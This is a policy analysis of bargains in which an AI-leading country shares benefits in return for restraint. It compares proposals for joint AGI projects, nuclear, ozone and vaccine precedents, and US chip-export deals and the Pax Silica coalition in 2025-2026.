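A recipient that helps run the leading AI project does not have to rely entirely on the leader's goodwill. Proposals for joint projects differ mainly in how much control they give to countries other than the United States.

In Belfield's partnership, the American government, its democratic allies and the main AI companies would pool money, chips, energy and researchers to train frontier models at a highly secure site. He thinks that making decisions by consensus, by one vote per country, or by votes based on contributions would each risk deadlock or an outvoted United States. He therefore expects Washington to decide after informing or consulting the others. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which the partners' financial contributions affect how much technology they receive and how soon they get their aircraft. Allies could negotiate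 terms before joining, object later, and leave if Washington ignored them.

In the 1960s, a group of countries founded Intelsat to build and own a global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents it as evidence that several countries can jointly run a commercially and strategically important technology, but does not claim that it is a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* uses the idea to propose a joint project whose main aims are to hold a monopoly on developing AGI and to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

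Under that proposal, a small group of democracies would found the project and ban frontier training outside it. Votes would be allocated by investment, with 52 percent for the United States, and each country that provided more than 1 percent of the money would have a board seat. The United States would run the project day to day, and the other members would have real influence over only a few decisions. The United States would win any vote that needed a simple majority. If some decisions required two-thirds, it would need almost 15 more percentage points from its partners, so their power depends on which decisions require the larger majority. A recipient worried about a broken promise would want those decisions to include suspending a member's access and changing how members divide the benefits.

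In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom proposes that existing companies continue developing AGI and that people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Home governments would regulate the companies, perhaps in partnership with them, and strengthen protections against expropriation. Shareholders would vote on company matters in proportion to their shares and receive part of the profits.

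| Proposal | Who decides | What a recipient country would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield's allied partnership | The American government, after consulting allies and companies | Access on agreed terms, and the right to leave |
| Forethought's Intelsat model | The United States day to day; members jointly on a few major questions | An investment with votes attached |
| Bostrom's open global investment | Shareholders, within the home government's laws | Shares, if it can afford them |

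Shares avoid part of the commitment problem because the recipient owns them before anyone has won. But a 1 percent stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion costs $15 billion, which most poor countries can't afford. It also entitles the owner only to dividends, not to use of the company's models. One reader of Bostrom's proposal would accept it only on two conditions. Regulators would have to heavily dilute or redistribute existing owners' shares, so that a few early investors did not control the votes, and they would have to make companies spend most of the investment on safety research. Another reader objected that wealth is an arbitrary way to choose who controls such a powerful technology.

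### Speed, leaks and a member that can leave

Joint projects could be slow. The F-35 programme became notorious for delays and extra costs. Forethought would limit the partners' influence to a few decisions so that the United States can act quickly on everything else. Bostrom's proposal avoids the delay of building a new organisation, and he claims it has an advantage over the alternatives if AGI arrives soon. Belfield thinks a joint project would have such a clear lead that it could spend time on safety. That argument is weaker if China is close behind, or if some American companies stay outside the project.

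Every additional partner could also leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. Belfield replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies and could keep the computers on American soil under American guard. He expects a joint project to be less secure than a purely American one but more secure than a private company.

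Keeping the whole project in the United States makes it easier for the strongest member to withdraw and keep the results. Belfield relies on the allies' right to withdraw, but that right gives them little protection once the project has succeeded. For example, he says that Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists but had no part in its decisions and could not get access to the bomb after the war.

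Forethought's proposal would divide control over the compute and the model weights among the members, so that the United States could not simply take them. This would place more of the project beyond American guards, which increases the risk of leaks. It might also fail against a determined leader that had kept a copy of the weights and enough of its own chips to run them. The partners could then stop supplying machines and memory chips, but that would matter only if the leader still needed them.

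## What do earlier bargains of this kind show?

Governments have offered benefits in return for restraint before. Four of these bargains, over nuclear technology, North Korea's reactors, the ozone layer and Covid-19 vaccines, are old enough that we can compare what each side promised with what it did.

### Atoms for Peace

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once a system of international inspections was working. The Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first, and the talks failed. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

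Atoms for Peace, which Amodei cites as a precedent, asked for much less. Countries received research reactors, fuel and training in return for only a promise of peaceful use. The IAEA, founded in 1957, grew out of Eisenhower's 1953 speech announcing the programme. Its safeguards use accounting, seals, cameras and inspections to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

The early checks usually covered only what a foreign supplier had provided. A country could accept inspections of an American reactor and build another that no foreigner visited. The promises were also vague. Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974, but maintained that it had kept its promise because the test was a "peaceful nuclear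 explosion".

### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which took effect in 1970, made the condition stricter. Under Article II, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Under Article III, they accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, and every member promises to export such material only under safeguards.

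In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all members, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

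In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers' promises are less precise than those of the other members. Inspectors can check whether uranium is missing from a store, but there is no clear point at which an exchange of technology stops being "the fullest possible" or a negotiator stops acting in "good faith". Under Article V, the nuclear powers also promised to provide peaceful nuclear explosions cheaply, for instance to dig canals, but this proved impractical and no country ever received one.

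A forum at H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), which publishes reviews of international history, disputes the common description of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a grand bargain in which most countries gave up the bomb in exchange for technology and disarmament. It describes the United States and the Soviet Union as colluding to prevent proliferation for reasons that were not especially noble. Moscow, for example, wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb. If so, the superpowers would have pressed for the treaty without much concern for its promises of technology and disarmament (Articles IV and VI), which mainly made it easier for other countries to sign.

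The non-nuclear states have mostly kept their side of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it, and only North Korea has left. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s.

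The nuclear powers have a mixed record on disarmament. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five powers has disarmed. The American Foreign Policy Council (2026) cites an American commander's figure of 4,600 Russian weapons and Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal will grow from just over 600 weapons in 2024 to 1,500 by 2035.

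The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of members could extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. Short extensions would have given the non-nuclear states a new chance to bargain each time, but in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, and the nuclear powers promised, among other things, to conclude a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators finished the ban, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has still not taken effect. The non-nuclear states kept the right to leave the treaty on three months' notice, but few of them could credibly threaten to do so.

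### Suppliers tighten the terms, then make an exception

India's test persuaded the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agree on common export rules. The United States also tried to stop sales of plants that can produce bomb material. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) lists proposed sales to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. The United States at least partly succeeded in blocking each sale or adding safeguards. Iran had already joined the treaty, but its suppliers still limited "the fullest possible exchange" that the treaty promised.

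In 1978 the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act made exports conditional on safeguards at all of a country's nuclear facilities, including those the United States had not supplied. The other suppliers adopted the same rule in 1992. The American law also applied to existing deals, including a 1963 agreement to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power plant. India refused to accept safeguards at all its facilities, so the United States could not continue the supply, and France took it over in 1982. India's nuclear test had provoked the new rule, but the case shows that a leading country's legislature can add conditions to a contract fifteen years after it was made.

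The leader then relaxed the rule for the country that had prompted it. President Bush and Prime Minister Singh agreed on civilian nuclear trade in 2005, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 rule. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty, but agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and repeated that it would not test. In *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, his 2008 doctoral dissertation, Fuhrmann attributes the American offer to a wish to balance China. Countries that had given up the bomb in order to trade could see that India now had much the same trade without giving it up. An AI coalition would be similarly tempted to relax its standards for a large country that rejected them but seemed useful against China.

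### Did the benefits help to spread the bomb?

Fuhrmann tested whether Atoms for Peace led countries to start the nuclear weapons programmes it was meant to prevent. He used more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and counted how many entitled each country to technology, material or knowledge in each year. He then used a statistical model to estimate how that count affected the hazard rate, roughly the yearly chance that a country without a weapons programme would start one, while controlling for wealth, industry, military disputes, rivalries and alliances.

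Each extra agreement was associated with an 11 percent higher hazard of starting a programme and a 12 percent higher hazard of acquiring a bomb. Fuhrmann estimates that Argentina's hazard of starting a programme was 88 percent higher in 1978, when it had 23 agreements, than in 1968, when it had 15. He gets this figure by adding eight increases of 11 percent, but in this type of model the increases compound, so it should be about 130 percent. Even so, the effect is small compared with others, such as that of having a long-standing rival, which raised the hazard by 868 percent.

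Weapons programmes are so rare that a large relative increase still leaves a small risk. If a country has a 0.2 percent chance of starting one in any year, ten more agreements would raise that to about 0.57 percent. Over twenty years, the total risk would be about 11 percent instead of about 4 percent. A supplier might accept that for one customer but should worry about it across fifty.

In *Spreading Temptation*, a published article based on the same research, Fuhrmann (2009) concludes that even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists, makes nuclear weapons more likely to spread, especially to countries that feel threatened. He argues that knowledge and equipment make a bomb cheaper, and that the people running an established nuclear program may come to want one. Matthew Kroenig and three other scholars replied in the same journal (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). In his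 own work, Kroenig blames a much narrower kind of help, namely bomb designs, bomb-grade material and the plants that make it. Fuhrmann included this "sensitive" help in his models and still found that ordinary agreements made the spread of weapons more likely.

A harder problem is telling whether civilian nuclear aid leads countries to seek weapons or the reverse. A government that secretly wants a bomb has reason to collect civilian agreements first, and suppliers may favour the kind of country that wants bombs. Fuhrmann's own dissertation supports the second possibility, finding that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, while states that had legally renounced them were less likely to. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, a separate article by Fuhrmann, finds that suppliers mostly gave aid for strategic reasons, with little support for the idea that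 they did so to limit proliferation. This evidence suggests that the benefit Article IV promised often went to friends of the supplier, whether or not they had met the condition.

Miller looked instead at nuclear power programmes, counting any country with a power reactor in operation or under construction. Between 1954 and 2000, such countries had a 0.51 percent chance per year of starting a weapons programme, against 0.20 percent for others. When he counted only countries with a reactor in operation, the order reversed, with 0.17 percent for those countries and 0.25 percent for others. He also ran nine regression models with different controls. Nuclear power was associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons in seven of them, but none of the nine results was statistically significant at the 95 percent level. He concedes that both power programmes and weapons programmes are too rare for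 his tests to detect a modest effect.

Timing also counts against a simple link between nuclear power and the bomb. Of 17 countries that sought the bomb after 1954, only five had begun building a power reactor beforehand, and only Argentina had one running. Four of the nine countries with a power programme went on to get the bomb, as did three of the eight without one.

Miller's and Fuhrmann's findings are less contradictory than they look, because Miller leaves out the research reactors and training that make up much of Fuhrmann's data. India got the material for its bomb from a research reactor. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Suppliers cannot take back the knowledge such agreements spread, whereas a country with a working power plant continues to depend on them.

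Miller thinks this dependence, and the attention a power programme draws from foreign intelligence agencies, offset the technical help. When he wrote, thirty-one countries ran nuclear power plants, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A country caught seeking weapons could lose its fuel supply, and with it the electricity from its reactors. In AI, remote access to a model is the nearest equivalent of reactor fuel, while training engineers resembles the technical help that worried Fuhrmann. But a government set on cheating could avoid both the dependence and the scrutiny by refusing the offer. Iraq, Israel, North Korea and Syria all pursued weapons without a power programme as cover.

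### Did the treaty or the threat of punishment restrain anyone?

Countries that wanted nuclear weapons had good reason not to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so the fact that no member has built a bomb under safeguards is weaker evidence for the treaty than it sounds. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* discusses 13 quantitative studies with varying results, and whether statistics can settle the question at all. In Fuhrmann's models, membership was clearly associated with fewer new weapons programmes when he used one list of programme start dates, but not when he used another.

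Fuhrmann later came to view the treaty more favourably. With Yonatan Lupu, he argued in 2016 that it works partly by giving countries information about one another, which makes cheating riskier. A country that trusts the inspections of its neighbour has less reason to seek its own bomb. This benefit comes from other recipients' compliance, and the leader could not easily take it away.

The evidence for threats is somewhat clearer. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that American sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred countries from starting them. Congress made the threat credible with laws in the late 1970s. Countries that depended on the United States then mostly stayed away from weapons, and only isolated regimes defied it. A count of only the sanctions actually imposed therefore shows mostly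 failures. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. South Korea and Taiwan started programmes but gave them up.

Those two countries also relied on American soldiers or weapons, so the threat concerned much more than trade. Bell et al. (2023) list alliances, arms transfers and troop deployments alongside sanctions and civilian nuclear cooperation as American tools against proliferation. Security guarantees, rather than civilian benefits, may therefore have produced some of the restraint.

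American leverage also depends on how many other suppliers there are. *The US Role in Global Nuclear Energy Market*, in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses the worry that Russia and China offer poorer countries reactors quickly and with few conditions. CNAS and CSIS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* expects sanctions to lose force as other countries learn to get around them and American financial dominance erodes.

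### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but kept its reactors secret from the IAEA until 1992. By then, according to the agency's analysis, it had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. After a crisis in which the United States considered bombing the reactor site, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994.

North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon, stop building two larger reactors, stay in the treaty and let inspectors watch the freeze. It would dismantle all these facilities later. The United States agreed to organise the supply of two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. Both sides promised to move towards normal relations.

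The freeze held for eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which by American estimates could have made plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. Its partners delivered much less of what they had promised. Two weeks after the signing, Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress. Because the framework was not a treaty, Congress had never voted on it, but lawmakers had to approve money for the oil each year. Shipments often came late. A consortium that included South Korea and Japan paid for the reactors, and construction of the first began only in 2002, a year before North Korea was supposed to receive it. Washington eased few sanctions before 2000, and the two countries never established normal relations.

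North Korea cheated too. By the late 1990s it was buying equipment to enrich uranium, which gave it another way to make a bomb, without a reactor. American officials confronted it in October 2002, and the oil shipments stopped the next month. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. The consortium halted construction later that year. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

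People still dispute whether the late deliveries drove North Korea to cheat or whether it would have cheated anyway. Both could be true, since a government that doubts the other side's word has reason to keep a secret alternative. Millar, Lopez and colleagues (2020) argue in *From Crisis to Opportunity* that policy towards North Korea had limited success when it included economic and political incentives. The agreement collapsed, but it did stop North Korea from producing new plutonium for eight years.

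The framework also shows how a freeze affects what each side stands to gain or lose from a breach. North Korea's reactor and about 8,000 used fuel rods stayed in the country under seal. When the deal failed, North Korea broke the seals and had plutonium for several more bombs within a year or so. Keeping the reactor and rods protected North Korea against an American breach but left the United States badly exposed to a North Korean one. A frozen AI laboratory would give the country that kept it less protection, because it would lose its value much faster than plutonium does.

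### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs were in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Poorer countries used small amounts of CFCs but expected to use much more, and a large enough increase would have undone other countries' cuts.

Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries agreed to cut CFCs first, and countries that used little of them received ten extra years. The protocol also penalised non-members by barring members from importing their CFCs from 1990 and from exporting CFCs to them from 1993. A country that stayed out would therefore lose foreign supplies of the chemicals and, in time, export markets for products containing them.

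China and India still refused to join without help paying for substitutes. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover the extra costs of switching, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. They set it at $160 million for three years and promised up to $80 million more if the two joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and the world has now phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals the protocol controls.

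Two features of the fund protect recipients against a broken promise. Seven poorer and seven richer countries sit on its governing committee, and if they cannot agree, a decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group. The 1990 text also says that poorer countries' capacity to comply will depend on receiving the money and technology, so if rich countries stopped paying, recipients would have written grounds for slowing their own cuts. Donors have now given more than $4 billion.

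Members of the Montreal Protocol have cheated. In one large case, scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. CFCs mix into the atmosphere, so stations thousands of kilometres away can measure them, but a secret AI training run releases nothing comparable.

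The protocol was also an easier bargain than most. Chemical companies such as DuPont were developing substitutes and could profit from a ban. CFCs released anywhere would harm rich countries, so they needed poorer countries' restraint as much in 2010 as in 1990. They could not expect a decisive victory that would end this need and weaken their reason to keep their side of the bargain.

### COVAX

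In 2020, Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, launched COVAX with the World Health Organization (WHO) and a research fund to buy and share Covid-19 vaccines. Rich countries could pay in to reserve doses for themselves, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer economies. Recipients had to do little beyond planning how to give the injections and promising to cover manufacturers' legal liability. The important promises came from rich countries, which agreed to finance a common pool and later to donate surplus doses.

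COVAX let rich governments also buy vaccines directly from manufacturers, and most did. They had cash ready while COVAX was still raising money, so manufacturers served them first. In January 2021 the WHO's director-general said that at least 49 richer countries had administered 39 million doses, while one of the poorest countries had administered 25. Canada had ordered enough vaccine to cover its people several times over but still took nearly a million doses from COVAX, as its contract allowed.

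| | Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| COVAX doses by the end of 2021 | 2 billion | Just under 1 billion |
| Rich countries' donations, as of October 2021 | 1.8 billion, over various periods | 261 million |
| COVAX doses by the end of 2023 | No separate target | Almost 2 billion |

The donation figures come from the People's Vaccine Alliance, a campaign group, and some pledges were not yet due. COVAX eventually shipped about as many doses as it had first promised, but two years late. By then many people had caught the disease, and some governments were refusing doses because they had more than they could use. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any vaccine.

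Like rich countries, India put its own people first. COVAX's main supplier was the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government stopped vaccine exports, though it had been exporting generously a few weeks earlier. COVAX received almost nothing more from the institute until November. An AI coalition might respond in the same way to a shortage of chips, even if it sincerely meant to share them.

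### Which features an AI bargain would have

These four cases are not a fair sample, because they are famous partly for having gone very well or very badly. Less famous deals might show a different pattern. The Montreal Protocol also combined a fund, trade limits, cheap substitutes and reliable detection, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

A refusal to sell would have more force with AI than with nuclear technology, but civilian and military uses would be harder to separate. Countries could build reactors, and even the centrifuges that enrich uranium, without a supplier's help. Miller cites research by R. Scott Kemp showing that centrifuges required only modest technical skill, and that most countries that developed their own did so undetected. By contrast, very few countries could now make an advanced AI chip. However, using a power reactor to make bombs takes further equipment,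 whereas the same general AI model that helps design a medicine can also help with weapons research.

The coalition would also be asking for restraint earlier in the contest than the 1968 nuclear treaty did. By then the five nuclear powers already had their weapons, and the treaty set a cutoff date that separated them from everyone else. The only offer from a sole possessor of nuclear weapons came in 1946, and that negotiation failed over who would disarm first. The table below is a judgment based on a handful of cases, and it uses Amodei's version of the AI offer as the standard.

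| Feature | Where it helped, or its absence hurt | Would the AI bargain have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients need a continuing supply from a few sellers | Reactor fuel gave suppliers leverage | Yes, for remote access and chips, unless rivals sell them too |
| Outsiders lose trade | The CFC trade limits drew countries in | Yes, through export controls |
| Others can detect cheating | Air samples exposed CFC production; inspectors missed North Korea's enrichment | Partly, for very large data centres |
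| The leader limits itself as well | Rich countries cut CFCs first; the nuclear powers kept their arsenals | No, because the leader is meant to stay ahead |
| Recipients help to control the benefit | The ozone fund's committee | No, although some proposals for joint projects include it |
| The benefit arrives as the recipient gives something up | Ozone grants paid for new factories; North Korea's reactors were years late | Only partly, since the largest benefits come later |
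| Supply is plentiful when the time comes to share | Vaccines were scarce, and producers served themselves first | Unlikely for chips, more likely for medicines |

The coalition can more easily supply the features that put pressure on recipients than the ones that reassure them. Belfield's proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would correct this slightly by giving an AI agency the IAEA's two tasks of spreading benefits and checking compliance. He notes that the nuclear system took decades to build. Other suppliers took fourteen years to adopt the American rule on full safeguards, and Iraq and Pakistan made much of their progress towards the bomb during that time.

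## What has the United States offered other countries, and on what terms?

Since January 2025 the United States has offered other countries chips, loans and a place in a coalition, usually with conditions. The two administrations that made these offers disagreed about who should have American AI and on what terms. Neither adopted Amodei's plan, but their offers show what an AI-leading country has asked for in return.

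### Chip quotas for most of the world

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy advanced AI chips almost without limit. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, among them China and Russia, could buy almost none. All other countries, including Poland and India, had a quota.

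The basic quota allowed a country to import chips equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, then a leading AI chip, between 2025 and 2027. Elon Musk's company xAI had put twice that number into a single data centre in 2024. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the quota, which spared universities and small firms.

A government could double its quota by signing an agreement to bring its export controls, energy policy and technology security closer to American practice. A company in one of these countries could also apply for a special status that let it buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years if it met American security standards.

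The Framework was therefore a conditional offer of more chips to countries that aligned themselves with the United States. It did not require any country to promise to stay out of the race to build frontier AI, but the quota would have made it hard for most countries to enter without American approval. Officials could have enforced the quota at the point of sale instead of searching for secret data centres abroad.

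The rule bound exporters but gave foreign governments no right to any chips. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, partly because it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Most countries gained from the removal of a restriction, but the eighteen favoured countries lost an advantage over their neighbours after only four months.

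### Chips for investment in the Gulf

An older rule still required a licence to sell advanced chips to the Gulf states, Kazakhstan and several dozen other countries. The Trump administration used these licences to bargain with governments one at a time.

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a data-centre campus that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. Belfield expects the largest training run of 2030 to need about that much. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus, and American cloud companies would use much of its capacity. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42.

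In return, the UAE agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. It also agreed to align its national security rules more closely with American ones and to stop chips from reaching other countries. G42 had already made a similar concession in a private deal, agreeing to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

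Nvidia announced a parallel deal to supply several hundred thousand chips over five years to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

Chip exports still needed US licences after the announcements. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. For G42, that was about a third of the yearly number in the reported understanding. The United States can refuse further licences at any time, but it would struggle to recover chips already running in Abu Dhabi.

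These deals depend less on a distant promise than Amodei's plan does, because both sides give something up at roughly the same time. They also leave recipients considerable freedom. For example, Humain unveiled a platform in September 2026 that it had built on a Chinese company's open model, according to Business Standard.

### Loans for buying American AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. Under it, American companies form consortia and offer foreign buyers a complete package, from chips and cloud services to models and applications. If the Commerce Department selects a package, government lenders can support it with loans, guarantees and insurance. One aim of the order is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

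American officials expanded the programme at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. They announced more support from government lenders and a fund at the World Bank to help developing countries pay for AI. They also wanted to include foreign companies' products in the American packages, which would give some recipients a share of the sales.

The buyer's main obligation is to choose the American package. It does not have to drop its Chinese suppliers, although a tax office, for example, will find it expensive to switch once it has built its software around one package. The programme therefore resembles the subsidised access that Dennis and colleagues describe, and it has a strong commercial motive.

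A signed loan contract binds both sides, so it is firmer than most American offers. But the executive order does not entitle any foreign government to a loan, and the Export-Import Bank's lending for AI in the early 2020s would pay for only a few hundred advanced chips.

### What Pax Silica commits its members to

India joined Pax Silica at the New Delhi summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the coalition appears to be the front end of the US effort to promote its technology stack, the same combination of chips, software and services sold through the exports programme.

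Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. Accounts of its founding membership differ. ITIF, an American technology think tank, lists seven first signatories in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026): the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Hudson Institute (2026) names the same seven and counts Qatar and the UAE as the eighth and ninth. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* includes the Netherlands and the UAE among the founders. Longer lists like this one probably count governments that attended the launch but did not sign.

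Nine parties joined the coalition at its second summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The European Union (EU) and several European governments signed that week, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported. This brought the total to 24 by the end of June, counting the EU, and Italy joined in July, making it 25. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, so totals seem to differ partly because of how people count members that are not ordinary states. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial from Hong Kong, gives a total of 26 in November.

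The short *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to very little. They affirm, recognise, encourage and support various aims, and mostly describe their cooperation as an intention. The closest they come to promising a benefit is saying that they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the technology shaping the AI economy.

The declaration does not define a trusted partner or specify how much access one would receive. It also sets no notice period, lists no grounds for suspension and provides no way to settle disputes. The United States could refuse a member chips the day after it signed without clearly breaking the declaration.

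Members' obligations are just as loose. Signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, so each government still chooses its own policies, and no clause requires it to copy American export controls. Signatories also intend to cooperate on investment security, which in practice means screening foreign investors, and to act against unfair trade practices such as dumping (selling goods abroad at artificially low prices).

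Members also do not promise to forgo frontier AI. The declaration mentions frontier models only in a list of technologies the signatories want to work on together, and it does not mention democracy, surveillance or human rights.

At the launch, the State Department described the aim as reducing "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the department also denied intending to isolate any particular country. A recipient could reasonably wonder whether relying on the United States raises the same worry.

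### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, 35 countries and regions signed a separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement. Some of them belong to the Pax Silica coalition, and others had only expressed a wish to align with Washington on AI. Signing the statement did not make a country a member of the coalition.

Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the signatories agree to expand access to compute and data centres, encourage cross-border venture capital, and cooperate on energy research, minerals and semiconductors. They will also explore jointly exporting AI technology to partner countries.

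The American terms also favour light regulation, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict rules on AI. A country that adopted the strictest version of Amodei's safety standards might therefore fit poorly with those terms.

The commitment seems to have little practical effect, since Reuters describes the agreement on a shared vision as symbolic. The EU's AI law is much more extensive than that of the United States, and during talks about a technology dialogue, the EU's representative told Axios that its legislation was not up for negotiation. Axios expected the dialogue to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity, which are more valuable than anything the statement guarantees.

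### Can a country join both blocs?

Kazakhstan soon tested how exclusive the coalition was by also joining China's rival initiative. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June 2026, and on 16 July Kazakhstan was among the 29 governments that founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, found in October that Kazakhstan was still the only Pax Silica signatory that also belonged to WAICO.

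This embarrassed the State Department, which had welcomed Kazakhstan as the coalition's first Central Asian member and valued its critical minerals. On 14 August, Reuters reported on an internal draft of a letter to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026). Under the draft, signatories could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways".

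The draft letter describes signing the declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the framework is non-binding and that the letter is an attempt to make up for that. It would do this by adding a condition that the signatories had not accepted when they joined. The letter would also go to countries that had signed only the opportunity statement and were not yet members of the coalition it describes.

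No public evidence shows that the department sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when it would be sent or whether officials would change it first. The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". It may have abandoned the letter, sent it privately, or made the same point in meetings.

The department stated a similar condition in October, when it told the press that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that advanced a competing vision for super intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. This condition is broader than the draft's in one respect, because a country could engage with a Chinese initiative without joining it. It is also more flexible, because the department could decide that a WAICO member was not engaging substantively.

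That flexibility may explain why Kazakhstan was still in both groups in late November. Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, said in October that it was also considering joining WAICO. Expelling Singapore would hurt the coalition much more than expelling a new member, so its case would be a better test of whether the United States intends to enforce exclusivity.

Making countries choose between Pax Silica and WAICO could lead some to leave Pax Silica. Suppose a country values Pax Silica at 6 and WAICO at 4, and can currently have both for a total of 10. If it has to choose, it keeps Pax Silica and loses 4. A country that values Pax Silica at 4 and WAICO at 6 would leave for WAICO, and Pax Silica would lose that country's minerals, unless the United States improved its offer by more than 2. Nothing in Reuters' account suggests the draft letter included a better offer.

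### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a retreat that Helberg convened. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. Five of them (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) would have had chip quotas under the Diffusion Framework, so the inner group differs from the Biden administration's list of favoured allies.

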